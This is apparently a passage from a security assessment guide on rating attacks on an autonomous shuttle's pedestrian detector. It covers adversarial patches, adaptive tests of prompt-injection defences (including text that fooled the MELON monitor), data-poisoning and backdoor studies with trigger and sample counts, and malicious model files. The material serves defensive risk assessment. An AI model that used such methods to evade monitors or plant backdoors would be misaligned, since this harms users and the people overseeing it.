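Researchers also tested the attack in a laboratory by sticking patches from an office printer on a real stop sign. A small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked, and distance also mattered a lot. Lighting mattered less than the digital tests had suggested, so an assessor shouldn't rely on simulated light alone.

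Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that, with expertise in AI and security but limited time, they could not set up a reliable way to make robust patches. They thought this would lower any realistic threat assessment. Part of the difficulty was missing settings and faults in the published code, which took them a lot of programming time to deal with. That part of the finding is less relevant now because AI agents can do much of this work. Printing, placement and viewing angles remain difficult even with good code.

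Tracking over time helps the vehicle against some attacks and hurts it against others. Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory by showing them a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. A fake sign therefore has to work only once, while a sticker that hides a sign has to work every time. If the car has n independent chances and the attack works on each with probability p, then

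hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ, and faking with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, hiding succeeds 35 per cent of the time and faking almost always succeeds. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published range of about 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even with white-box access. The simple formula probably exaggerates the difficulty of hiding, because successive images look alike and an attack that fools one will often fool the next.

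Pedestrians move, so a vehicle can't store their positions for as long as it can store a sign's. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after the last detection. Even two seconds would help the shuttle, which covers about 11 metres in that time at 20 km/h and can stop in about 5 metres with moderate braking. A single good detection near the crossing may therefore be enough for the shuttle to stop in time, so the patch in Path A has to hide the pedestrian for most of the approach.

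A flat patch may not be enough to attack a system that uses sensor fusion, which combines a camera with other sensors such as LiDAR (distance measurement by laser). Gupta and Passerone describe attacks that work despite fusion, including one tested on five models that combine camera and LiDAR data, and others that use 3D-printed objects. With fusion, the attacker needs a different and usually harder method, but an attack is still possible.

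Later checks can stop an attack that has fooled every sensor. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. An attacker has to get past every layer and gets no immediate feedback, which makes it hard to learn from failed attempts. A separate emergency brake could provide a similar check in a vehicle, although anyone watching could see at once whether the brake worked.

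### Effort or success

These obstacles add points only when the attacker can and must do more work to overcome them. Conditions the attacker can't control, such as the weather on the day or where a pedestrian steps off the kerb, lower the chance of success but don't change the effort required.

| Obstacle | Factor it can raise | What only lowers success |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and angle | Elapsed time, to optimise and test for more views | The pedestrian's exact position |
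| Light | Elapsed time, to test at different hours | Weather on the day |
| Printing and placing | Elapsed time; equipment if an ordinary printer isn't enough | Small errors when putting up the patch |
| Tracking over frames | Elapsed time and expertise, to make the patch work throughout the approach | Brief moments when the patch fails |
| Sensor fusion | Expertise and equipment, to fool another kind of sensor | Chance differences between sensor readings |
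| Later checks | Knowledge of the target, or window of opportunity if the attacker learns about the checks by testing | Checks that happen to catch the error |

An attacker may also accept a low success rate instead of doing the extra work to raise it. If a shuttle passes every ten minutes for twelve hours, a patch that works on one pass in twenty still works three or four times a day. Somebody has to be crossing at that moment to be harmed, but the attacker needn't be there. The assessor should therefore record the success rate alongside the points instead of converting it into points.

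### Re-rating a patch tuned on the vehicle

Suppose a patch made on substitutes fools the shuttle's detector in the laboratory, but the complete shuttle still brakes. To succeed, the attacker has to adjust the patch on a real shuttle.

Tencent's researchers did something similar with the Tesla's automatic wipers, which use a neural network to recognise rain on the windscreen. Their digital attack changed pixels all over the image, which nobody can do to a real scene, so they placed a screen in view of the camera and had an algorithm adjust the picture on it according to the car's rain score. Black and white dots barely raised the score, probably because the camera couldn't resolve them, but a texture resembling cells or water set off the wipers. The researchers could read the score because they controlled the car's computer. Someone attacking the shuttle without that control would see only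 whether it brakes, and would need more attempts.

For Path A, the values would be:

- Elapsed time, 4: up to a month of adjusting and testing.
- Expertise, 6: no toolkit covers the complete shuttle, so an expert has to work out why a patch fails and redesign it.
- Knowledge of the target, 0: the tests replace confidential design data.
- Window of opportunity, 4: the attacker needs a shuttle for some weeks.
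- Equipment, 4: a moving dummy, a large outdoor screen for trying out patterns and instruments to record the shuttle's reactions. The shuttle itself counts under window of opportunity.

The sum is 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18, or medium. Path A's first rating was also 18, but 7 of its points were for confidential knowledge, which this attacker doesn't need.

The medium rating depends on expertise and equipment. An attacker with moderate skill and an ordinary printer who tests patches on passing shuttles scores (4, 3, 0, 4, 0) = 11, which gives a high feasibility rating. Requiring an expert would raise the score to 14, and requiring special equipment instead would raise it to 15. Either score gives a medium rating, so the developer has to show that the attack requires at least one of them.

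Testing also has to rule out attackers with fewer resources. The most informative test uses a patch made with full access to the detector. If this patch fools the detector when it is tested alone, but the complete shuttle still stops for a dummy, an attacker with only design data and a spare camera module would probably fail too. The developer should repeat the test with patches made using several substitute models, at normal speed, in different light and with the dummy in different places. Deciding when claimed resistance of this kind may lower a rating is part of the analysis of robustness tests.

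A failed low-effort attack doesn't show how much work a successful one takes. To find out, somebody has to try tuning a patch on the shuttle and log the days, skills and equipment used. The log matters most for elapsed time, because if the work takes longer than a month, that value rises from 4 to at least 17, which brings the total to at least 31 and the rating down to very low. The developer also needs evidence about access. If an attacker can easily rent the same model of shuttle for a day, and a day is enough, the window of opportunity falls to 1 and the total to 15, which is still medium. If every shuttle is under guard, the window rises to 10 and the total to 24, which is low.

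Without such tests, the assessor should keep the 5 points and the high rating. Even with them, the 18 points apply only until someone publishes a patch that works on this shuttle, because later attackers can print that patch, which takes only 1 point.

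## Turning robustness test results into a rating

If a patch works only after someone has tuned it on a real shuttle, Path A scores 18 points instead of 5, but the developer needs tests to show that the tuning is necessary. Robustness tests usually produce the attack success rate, the largest input change the testers allowed, the number of queries and the computing time. The rating is based on the attacker's time, skill, information, access and equipment. Testers know most of this while they work but seldom write it down, so the assessor should agree with them before testing starts on how to convert the results into a rating.

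### From test results to points

The conversion has four steps:

1. Fix the attacker and the goal. The assessor states what the attacker knows, what they can reach and what counts as success. In Path A, success means that the shuttle doesn't brake for a person on the crossing. A missed detection in one video frame is not enough.
2. Test the whole system. ETSI describes tests for the machine-learning component alone, but points out that its integration with other components needs testing too. For Path A, this means driving a complete shuttle towards a dummy.
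3. Choose a success rate that would satisfy the attacker, and log the effort it takes to reach it. The log should include the effort that went into failed attempts.
4. Enter each logged quantity under a factor.

| Test result or log entry | Factor |
|---|---|
| Working days | Elapsed time |
| Computing time | Elapsed time if the attacker has to wait for it; equipment if it needs unusual hardware |
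| Queries or trial runs | Elapsed time; also window of opportunity if the attacker could lose access |
| Testers' skills | Expertise, if less skilled testers fail |
| Design documents | Knowledge of the target, if testers without them fail |
| Special tools | Equipment, if testers with ordinary tools fail |
| Permitted change to the input | None |
| Success rate | None |
| Alarms set off | None |

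The conditions in the table matter because testers often have more expertise or information than the attack requires. If an expert with design documents succeeds, this doesn't show that the attack requires the expertise or the documents. Only a comparison with testers who lack them can show that.

A robustness test limits how much the input can be changed, but attackers don't have to stay within that limit. Many image tests allow only changes too small to see, and a model that passes may still miss a pedestrian next to a large, colourful poster. The assessor should check that the limit fits the attack path before using any of the test's other figures.

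How the goal is defined can change the success rate more than the choice of attack does. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a language model to answer requests it should refuse. The original study reported 89 per cent success for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31 per cent for an older one, GCG. But Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request and in effect needed only one success, while GCG had a single try. With 392 independent tries, a method that succeeds on 1 per cent of tries would score 98 per cent. The definition of success matters as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100 per cent of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50 per cent of the time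 when a language model judged the answers.

The success rate has no factor of its own, although part of it can sometimes be counted under elapsed time. Breier and Hou do this for hardware attacks that seldom work on the first try. In one of their examples, reading out an instrument cluster's software took about 300,000 voltage glitches, and the roughly three days the attacker spent on them count as elapsed time. An attacker who has placed a roadside patch gets new tries without further work, so the patch's success rate is not included in the points.

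There is no factor for detection either. Using the standard's example matrix, ud din and Ahmed got the maximum risk value of 5 for their stealthy lane-keeping attack, but also for four cruder attacks, including one that replayed readings. They therefore added an evasion factor to one of the standard's example formulas, R = 1 + I × F, where I is impact and F is feasibility. An organisation that does the same should also keep the unadjusted value, because adjusted values cannot be compared with those in other assessments.

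### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a patch works on 2 per cent of passes. If the passes are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent.

If a shuttle passes every ten minutes for twelve hours a day, 100 passes take about a day and a half. A detector that resists the patch 98 per cent of the time therefore gives little protection if the patch stays up for a few days and people are constantly crossing. This is why the success rate in step 3 can be low.

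But real attempts are not independent. Consecutive passes share the same patch, the same crossing and similar light, so if one fails, the next probably will too. In tests on production cars by Wang and colleagues, each sticker worked on a given car in either all three runs or none. An attacker who watches the results can also improve the patch, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed, and staff who notice something odd can remove the patch, which ends the attempts.

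The formula also assumes that every case is equally vulnerable. Here a case might be one crossing at one time of day. The following three systems all have an average success rate of 2 per cent, and the calculation treats attempts within each case as independent:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in every case | 18% | 87% |
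| 4% in half of the cases, 0% in the rest | 17% | 49% |
| 100% in one case out of fifty, 0% in the rest | 2% | 2% |

The last system is the safest if the attacker has to take whatever case comes, but the worst if they can choose the case. Suppose its weak case is the hospital crossing in low evening sun. An attacker who finds this out puts the patch there and succeeds every evening, while the test report gives an average success rate of 2 per cent. Testers should therefore report the success rate for each case, and the assessor should use the highest rate among the cases that the attacker can choose.

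There is good evidence from language models that vulnerability varies this much. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes how average success rates, for jailbreaks as well as for mathematics problems, rise with the number of attempts along a power law, which is much slower than the independence formula predicts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain such curves by assuming that each harmful request has its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution. For large N, the share of requests that succeed within N attempts is then about

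1 − c × N^(−α),

where α and c depend on the distribution. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so extra attempts help slowly. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 4.9 has an average of 2 per cent. It gives α = 0.1 and c = 1.16, and the formula predicts success for 27 per cent of requests after 100 attempts and 42 per cent after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack succeeded more often than another with a single attempt but less often with 15. So a ranking of attacks or defences is reliable only for the number of attempts tested.

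I would be wary of using the formula for a vehicle, though, because the distribution it assumes may not fit. In the *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tests, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others succeeded only rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution couldn't represent this pattern. The results of sticker attacks on production cars look more like this pattern than like a smooth curve.

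A test in which no attack succeeds also needs enough attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 attempts with no successes to keep below 5 per cent the risk of wrongly certifying a system that fails 1 per cent of the time. For a system that fails 2 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 149. At one pass every two minutes on a test track, 149 attempts take about five hours of driving for a single combination of place, light and patch, so six combinations would take about 30 hours.

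### Testers who adapt to the defence

Repeating a test doesn't help if the testers are using the wrong adversarial patch. Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, which shows only that those attacks fail. Real attackers change an attack when they see it fail.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They tuned their attacks to each defence, using gradients, an attacking model trained by trial and error, a model that rewrote attacks and selected promising ones, and human attackers. The success rate was above 90 per cent for most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model focused on the request. Fixed attacks had succeeded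 against it as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An automated search with no information about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Given a description of the defence, the search adapted by finding text that told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only writing a summary. The model then did not repeat the malicious actions in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

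These numbers are strong evidence against fixed tests, but an assessor can't turn them into points. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power and say they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. The result for human attackers is even less suitable because it combines the results of more than 500 contest participants. Together, they succeeded in 100 per cent of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

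In most later results, fixed tests also overstate how well a defence works, though by varying amounts. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate across several defences on one small model rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. Leading models have also become harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack models with their external protections switched off. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 150 attempts in 87 per cent of scenarios and 320 attempts in 66 per cent. Agents run by weaker models hardly ever broke it within 150 attempts. A developer who had tested only with those weaker models would have reported near-perfect resistance,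 so the test report should name the attacking model as well as the method.

Some defences do withstand adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Only one leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks. It used a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked the model's answers before users saw them. The protection that accounts for the points may therefore be outside the model, which is another reason to test the whole system.

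A failed attack is good evidence that a system is strong only if the same attack would probably have beaten a weak one. Kaur gives the example of a test team that would break a weak system 90 per cent of the time and a strong one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is weak fall to a ninth of what they were, because 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9. If the team would fail equally often against both, its failure is not evidence either way. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, describes an adaptive attack that in most set-ups never had a single success to learn from. The paper does not report this as robustness, since the attack might have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

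For Path A, the testers should therefore know how the shuttle tracks pedestrians and which checks can trigger the brakes, even if a real attacker would have to find this out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) requires the same in its test protocol, where the attacker knows the rules the defence enforces. The testers also need time to redesign the patch after each failure. Before they start, they should check that their method works on an unprotected detector.

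### One score or several

Some researchers have tried to convert test results into risk scores automatically. They disagree about whether a single number can represent an attack.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, combine everything. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about a particular attacker, for instance how easily that attacker can alter the model's inputs, and each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1. FRAME multiplies the answers that matter for an attack, takes the logarithm and rescales the results to get a feasibility score F. The success rate S comes from a database of published attacks on similar systems. FRAME does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack and combines them into a likelihood:

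L = 1 − (1 − F_digital × S_digital) × (1 − F_physical × S_physical)

It then multiplies L by an impact score and by 10, and caps the result at 10.

This is convenient for ranking a long list of attacks, which is FRAME's purpose, but less suitable for rating feasibility. An easy attack that seldom works (F = 0.9, S = 0.2) and a hard one that nearly always works (F = 0.2, S = 0.9) both get a product of 0.18, but they need different defences. The rescaling also makes F relative, since the easiest attack on the list always gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. If the developer made every attack much harder, the easiest one would still get 1.

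Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system, but no vehicle. People who worked on each system said whether they agreed with the top five attacks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed the results and rated their accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. That is encouraging, but they had already seen FRAME's ranking when they judged it, and nobody compared it with an independent expert ranking or with real attacks. A language model had extracted the success rates from papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. The experts also noticed that the questionnaire didn't ask how many queries an attack needs.

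Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, reached the opposite conclusion about the attacker's effort, because seconds, memory and numbers of steps have no common unit. Their framework instead gives four separate results: the number of steps, the attack time, the computing resources and the damage. They tried it on one attack, using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to poison half the training images of a small, undefended traffic-sign classifier. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9 per cent of the processor and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory.

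The damage score was 4.62, but the paper describes it as the sum of four measures that can't exceed 1 each, and their published values add up to 3.89. The score must be a mistake or include something that the paper doesn't mention. Schröder and Breier had no other attacks to compare with, so they couldn't say whether 21 steps is a lot. The steps also differ greatly in difficulty, since choosing a trigger and programming an optimisation function each count as one. The 17 minutes are machine time and exclude the time it took to prepare the attack.

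FRAME has the broader evaluation, but I think Schröder and Breier are right about effort. The points method avoids the problem they raise by having experts grade each quantity before adding the grades. This gives the single rating that a TARA needs, but some steps in the table are arbitrary.

### No credit without evidence

The assessor needs a provisional rating until the tests are finished. Breier and Hou have a rule for this in hardware. Nobody can tell from a circuit diagram how long it takes to extract a key from a chip, so a very low feasibility rating amounts to a claim that the chip is resistant. Under their rule, the assessor gives no points for resistance until there is evidence of it. The assessor enters the points for a follower and replaces them when that evidence is available.

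An evaluation summary from the supplier can change the rating considerably. In the gateway example, an attack that extracts keys by measuring power consumption scores 27 points (very low feasibility) if the supplier provides a suitable summary. Without one, it scores 8 (high feasibility), and the risk value rises from 2 to 5. A description of the countermeasures is not enough. Breier and Hou mention a parity check meant to protect a cipher from laser attacks, which was ineffective because a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once.

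A supplier's summary is enough evidence if severe harm stays confined to the unit under attack. If the result carries over to other units, or someone has published a comparable attack, the assessor needs to see test results for hardware similar to the production hardware.

Breier and Hou didn't write the rule for models, but the main reason for it applies even more strongly to models, because so many published defences have failed under serious attack. FRAME has no such rule. To account for retraining on adversarial examples, it multiplies the risk score by the success rate that other papers report after retraining. In one example, this cut the top attack's score from 5.984 to 1.795, although nobody had retrained or attacked that system. The original score already includes a success rate, so if retraining did nothing and the rate stayed at 80 per cent, the score would still fall by a fifth.

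The best objection to the rule is that it will often give ratings that are too high. Most of the sticker attacks on production cars failed, and the rule would have rated all of them as if they had worked. If every untested model gets a high rating, the ratings also don't help the developer decide what to test first. Breier and Hou concede that their ten published attacks, all successful, can't show whether the rule demands too much. But the developer can still set priorities by impact, and running unnecessary tests is a less serious mistake than leaving a crossing unprotected.

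A more awkward difference is that tests of a model prove less. Nasr and colleagues note that an evaluation can only fail to show that a defence is broken. I think the rule still applies if the assessor gives points only for the effort that testers without better means found necessary, and not for effort that the developer merely expects an attack to take.

For Path A, the impact is severe and every shuttle runs the same detector, so the assessor should ask for full test results. Suppose the target is a patch that works on 2 per cent of passes at the worst crossing:

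| What the developer can show | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the detector was trained on adversarial examples | (1, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 5 | high |
| Known patches failed on the complete shuttle | (1, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 5 | high |
| Patches from several substitutes failed, but a proficient team with a printer reached the target after three weeks of trials on passing shuttles | (4, 3, 0, 4, 0) = 11 | high |
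| The proficient team failed too, and so did experts with ordinary equipment; experts with a moving dummy and a large screen reached the target within a month | (4, 6, 0, 4, 4) = 18 | medium |

The second row gets no credit because nobody adapted the patches. The rating in the fourth row depends on the failures as well as the success, because the failures show that the attack takes expert skill and special equipment. In each condition that an attacker could choose, each team that failed should have driven its best patch past the dummy at least 149 times without a success.

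If the experts with the special equipment have also failed after a month, the assessor should stay at 18 until a second team, working independently and with different methods, has failed as well. Concluding that the attack takes more than a month would lower the rating to very low, but one team's failure doesn't show that every team would need that long. In the contest by Nasr and colleagues, people broke all the scenarios in which the automated search had failed.

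## Rating data poisoning and compromised models

In Path B, the attacker compromises the detector before the shuttle drives, rather than attacking a finished shuttle as in Path A. The first estimate for Path B was (4, 6, 7, 4, 0) = 21, or low feasibility. That estimate did not distinguish between sources of training data, although images from websites where anyone can post are much easier to poison than images from the developer's own vehicles.

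An attacker can compromise a model before deployment in three ways, and each needs a separate rating. The attacker can poison the training data, tamper directly with the weights (the numbers that training produces), or hide a malicious program in the model file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, divides these attacks in much the same way.

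### The five factors before deployment

Abouelnaga and Jakobs count elapsed time until the attack has succeeded. Poisoned images have no effect until the developer has trained a model on them and installed it in the shuttles, so elapsed time includes the wait for the next retraining. This can distort the rating, because the attacker doesn't have to work during the wait. If an attacker posts images in March, elapsed time scores 4 points if the developer retrains every month, but 17 if it next retrains in September. The assessor should record the wait separately from the working time, and distrust a feasibility rating that is low only because the developer seldom updates its model.

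The window of opportunity is the attacker's access to data collection, labelling, the training run or a repository from which the developer downloads models. Its rating depends only on how long the access lasts and the risk of losing it, since the attacker has no samples of the product to use up yet.

Some attacks need only limited access to the training data. *Mirage* (2026) describes a backdoor for a LiDAR detector that leaves every label correct, so the attacker doesn't need access to the people who label the data. Gupta and Passerone mention intercepting the data during collection. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, adds that an attacker who controls the environment where a developer records training examples can poison them without touching the finished dataset.

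Knowledge of the target covers where the data comes from, how the developer filters and labels it, and what the model is for. The network's design matters less than in Path A, because the developer trains the model and the attacker only supplies training material. Expertise and equipment keep their usual meanings.

A backdoor also works only if someone presents the trigger to the trained model. This step seldom adds points to the rating because it usually takes no skill, for example when the trigger is a yellow umbrella carried over a crossing. If the trigger is a common object, the attacker can rely on strangers to present it by chance.

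### How much poison a model needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large datasets look safe, because even a tiny percentage of them is a lot of material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger datasets require more poison. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic conducted the study jointly.

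In one study, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of their data. In fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

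Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds in its summary that the attacker's main problem is getting material into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed.

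In a follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them further on only clean data to make them agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents explained in ordinary prose that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

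When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of prompts. The trigger in that test was a folder name that could easily occur on the victim's computer. With a trigger of rare characters, the figure was 10.5 per cent. With the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4 per cent in a single training run. So a backdoor can survive clean training, but planting this one reliably took far more than 250 documents.

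Results for other models vary too much to give a general number:

- *PoisonForge* (2026) reports an average success rate of 38.8 per cent over 12 language models when 10 fine-tuning examples, 1 per cent of the total, were poisoned.
- *Phantasia* (2026) used 1,000 poisoned examples on models that process both images and text. The attack worked 73 per cent of the time when the model answered questions about pictures and 20 per cent of the time when it wrote captions. Using 3,000 examples hardly helped.
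- *State Backdoor* (2026) poisoned 10 per cent of the training data of a robot-control model to get a success rate above 90 per cent.

*ShrinkBox* (2025) is closer to the shuttle, because it attacks an object detector used for collision avoidance. However, the researchers pasted the trigger into the image files, so the test doesn't show whether a printed trigger would work in the street. An assessor of a pedestrian detector therefore has no reliable minimum for the number of images an attack needs, and shouldn't give points merely because it might need thousands.

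### Getting the poison into the data

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, with a caption or label for each picture, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. They also bought six lapsed domain names for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

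To measure the effect of data poisoning, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60 per cent of the time. The attacker in this test could not change the captions, so the researchers looked for suitable ones among those paired with web addresses that an attacker could buy with $1,000.

Someone attacking a detector could do much the same by finding a web address that the dataset labels as an empty road and putting a picture of a person with a yellow umbrella there. But this attacker wants the detector to miss anyone with a yellow umbrella, whereas Carlini and colleagues only changed the label of one particular picture. The broader goal may take more images.

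Even brief access can be enough to poison training data. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes twice a month on a predictable schedule. If an attacker edits an article just before the copying process reaches it, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domain names to poison two image datasets, and found none. The prices are from 2023, and the maintainers of some datasets have since added protection.

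Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a public web archive. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with poison and ran the result through the text extraction and filters of an actual training pipeline. Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters. The chance of inclusion is therefore

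0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the data has to try about 190,000 pages, or a little over four a minute for a month, which a program can manage. Getting in the 500,000 documents used in the strongest test by Hu and colleagues would take nearly 400 million tries. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate does not account for spam filters and moderators.

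They also trained models on comments that favoured one brand over a rival. In their largest model, the poison raised the preference for that brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. Hu and colleagues' backdoor lasted much better, so an assessor can't assume either that later training removes poison or that the poison survives it.

### Tampered weights

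An attacker can also leave the data alone and publish a tampered model for developers to fine-tune on their own images. Fine-tuning often erased older backdoors, but Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, describe one that fine-tuning activates. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a public model on data like the victim's, and looks for a trigger that works on these copies but has no effect on the original.
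2. The attacker trains the original model both to do the victim's task and to respond to the trigger.
3. The attacker trains the model to ignore the trigger, and then publishes it. When the victim fine-tunes the model on clean images, the response comes back.

In one test, the attacker prepared the model with one collection of aerial photographs and the victim fine-tuned it on another. The finished model classified 89 per cent of clean photographs correctly. Adding the trigger changed its label to "parking lot" for 87 per cent of the photographs that showed something else. Jin and colleagues also tried seven defences. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or made the model much less useful, and the seventh works only on one family of models.

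The attacker has to guess the victim's task, which is easy for a pedestrian detector. The code is public, so someone with moderate skill could probably repeat the attack. But the trigger is a pattern added to the pixels of a digital image, and a person at a crossing can't alter the shuttle's camera images that way. The networks tested also classified whole images instead of locating people in them. The study is good evidence that a tampered model can pass through a developer's own training unnoticed, but weaker evidence that someone could use such a model to cause a collision.

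### Malicious code in a model file

Some model files contain a program as well as weights. Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, written for the security company NCC Group, explains how this works. Many machine-learning libraries save models with a Python tool called pickle, which can store code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Anley's team built files that gave them remote control of the machine that loaded them. The victim did not have to run the model, which could still work normally.

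In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported that a model on Hugging Face, a popular public site for sharing models, opened a remote connection when loaded and gave whoever was at the other end control of the computer.

A malicious file is a conventional software attack, and its remedies are conventional too. Anley recommends treating a downloaded model like downloaded code, which means checking where it came from, requiring a cryptographic signature and scanning it for malware. Developers can also use file formats that store only numbers. None of this protects against tampered weights, because a backdoor in the weights is just numbers. (Where a flaw in a library lets a file run code, that flaw may also have a CVSS score.)

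### What "easy injection" assumes

The "easy injection" that Pavlitska and colleagues rated as high depends on outsiders being able to add images to the dataset and the developer not checking them. They don't examine either assumption. They list the training pipeline as an asset but leave it out of the analysis because, they say, the limitations of neural networks don't affect the pipeline directly. They therefore rate an attack on the training data without establishing who can change that data. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and that no other experts validated them.

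The rating is right for a dataset built from public images. If the attacker also needed confidential details of how the developer selects images, and some weeks of access to the developer's storage, the points might be (4, 3, 7, 4, 0), for a total of 18, which is medium. The recommended treatment, monitoring the integrity of the dataset, would make injection harder, so the assessor should first find out whether the developer already does this.

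### Path B rated twice

Suppose first that the developer trains the detector only on images from its own shuttles, which staff select and label. To poison this data, an attacker has to get a job in the labelling team or recruit someone there, slip in images over several rounds of collection and wait for the next release. This takes up to six months. The simplest poison is an image with the wrong label, so moderate skill is enough and the 6 points for expertise in the first estimate were too many. The selection rules are confidential, and an attacker would find it hard to get access to the image storage and could easily lose it.

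If the developer adds images from a public dataset or starts from a public pre-trained model, the attacker can use published methods and code. The attacker can also see from the shuttle what the detector is for. Buying an expired domain name or uploading a model takes less than a day. If the developer collects new material and retrains every month, the whole attack can be completed within a month.

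| Source of the training material | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fleet, selected and labelled by staff | 17 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 37 | very low |
| Public images or a public pre-trained model | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | high |

In the upper rating, the 7 and the 10 points arguably count partly the same obstacle, because someone who joins the labelling team gets both the confidential rules and the access. The sum is 30 without the 7 points and 27 without the 10, and the feasibility rating is still very low in either case.

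Elapsed time matters more, because if the attacker needs only a month, the sum falls to 24 and the feasibility rating rises to low. An assessor who used the doubtful scale in Röttgermann and colleagues' paper, which gives six months 4 points, would wrongly get the same sum. The 17 points for six months are justified if the attacker has to work for more than a month, for instance to get hired, but not if most of the six months is spent waiting.

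The rating can also be too low. If the developer retrains only twice a year, the elapsed-time score rises to 17 and the sum to 21, so the rating falls from high to low even though the attacker does the same work. In that case the assessor should keep the high rating and note the retraining schedule.

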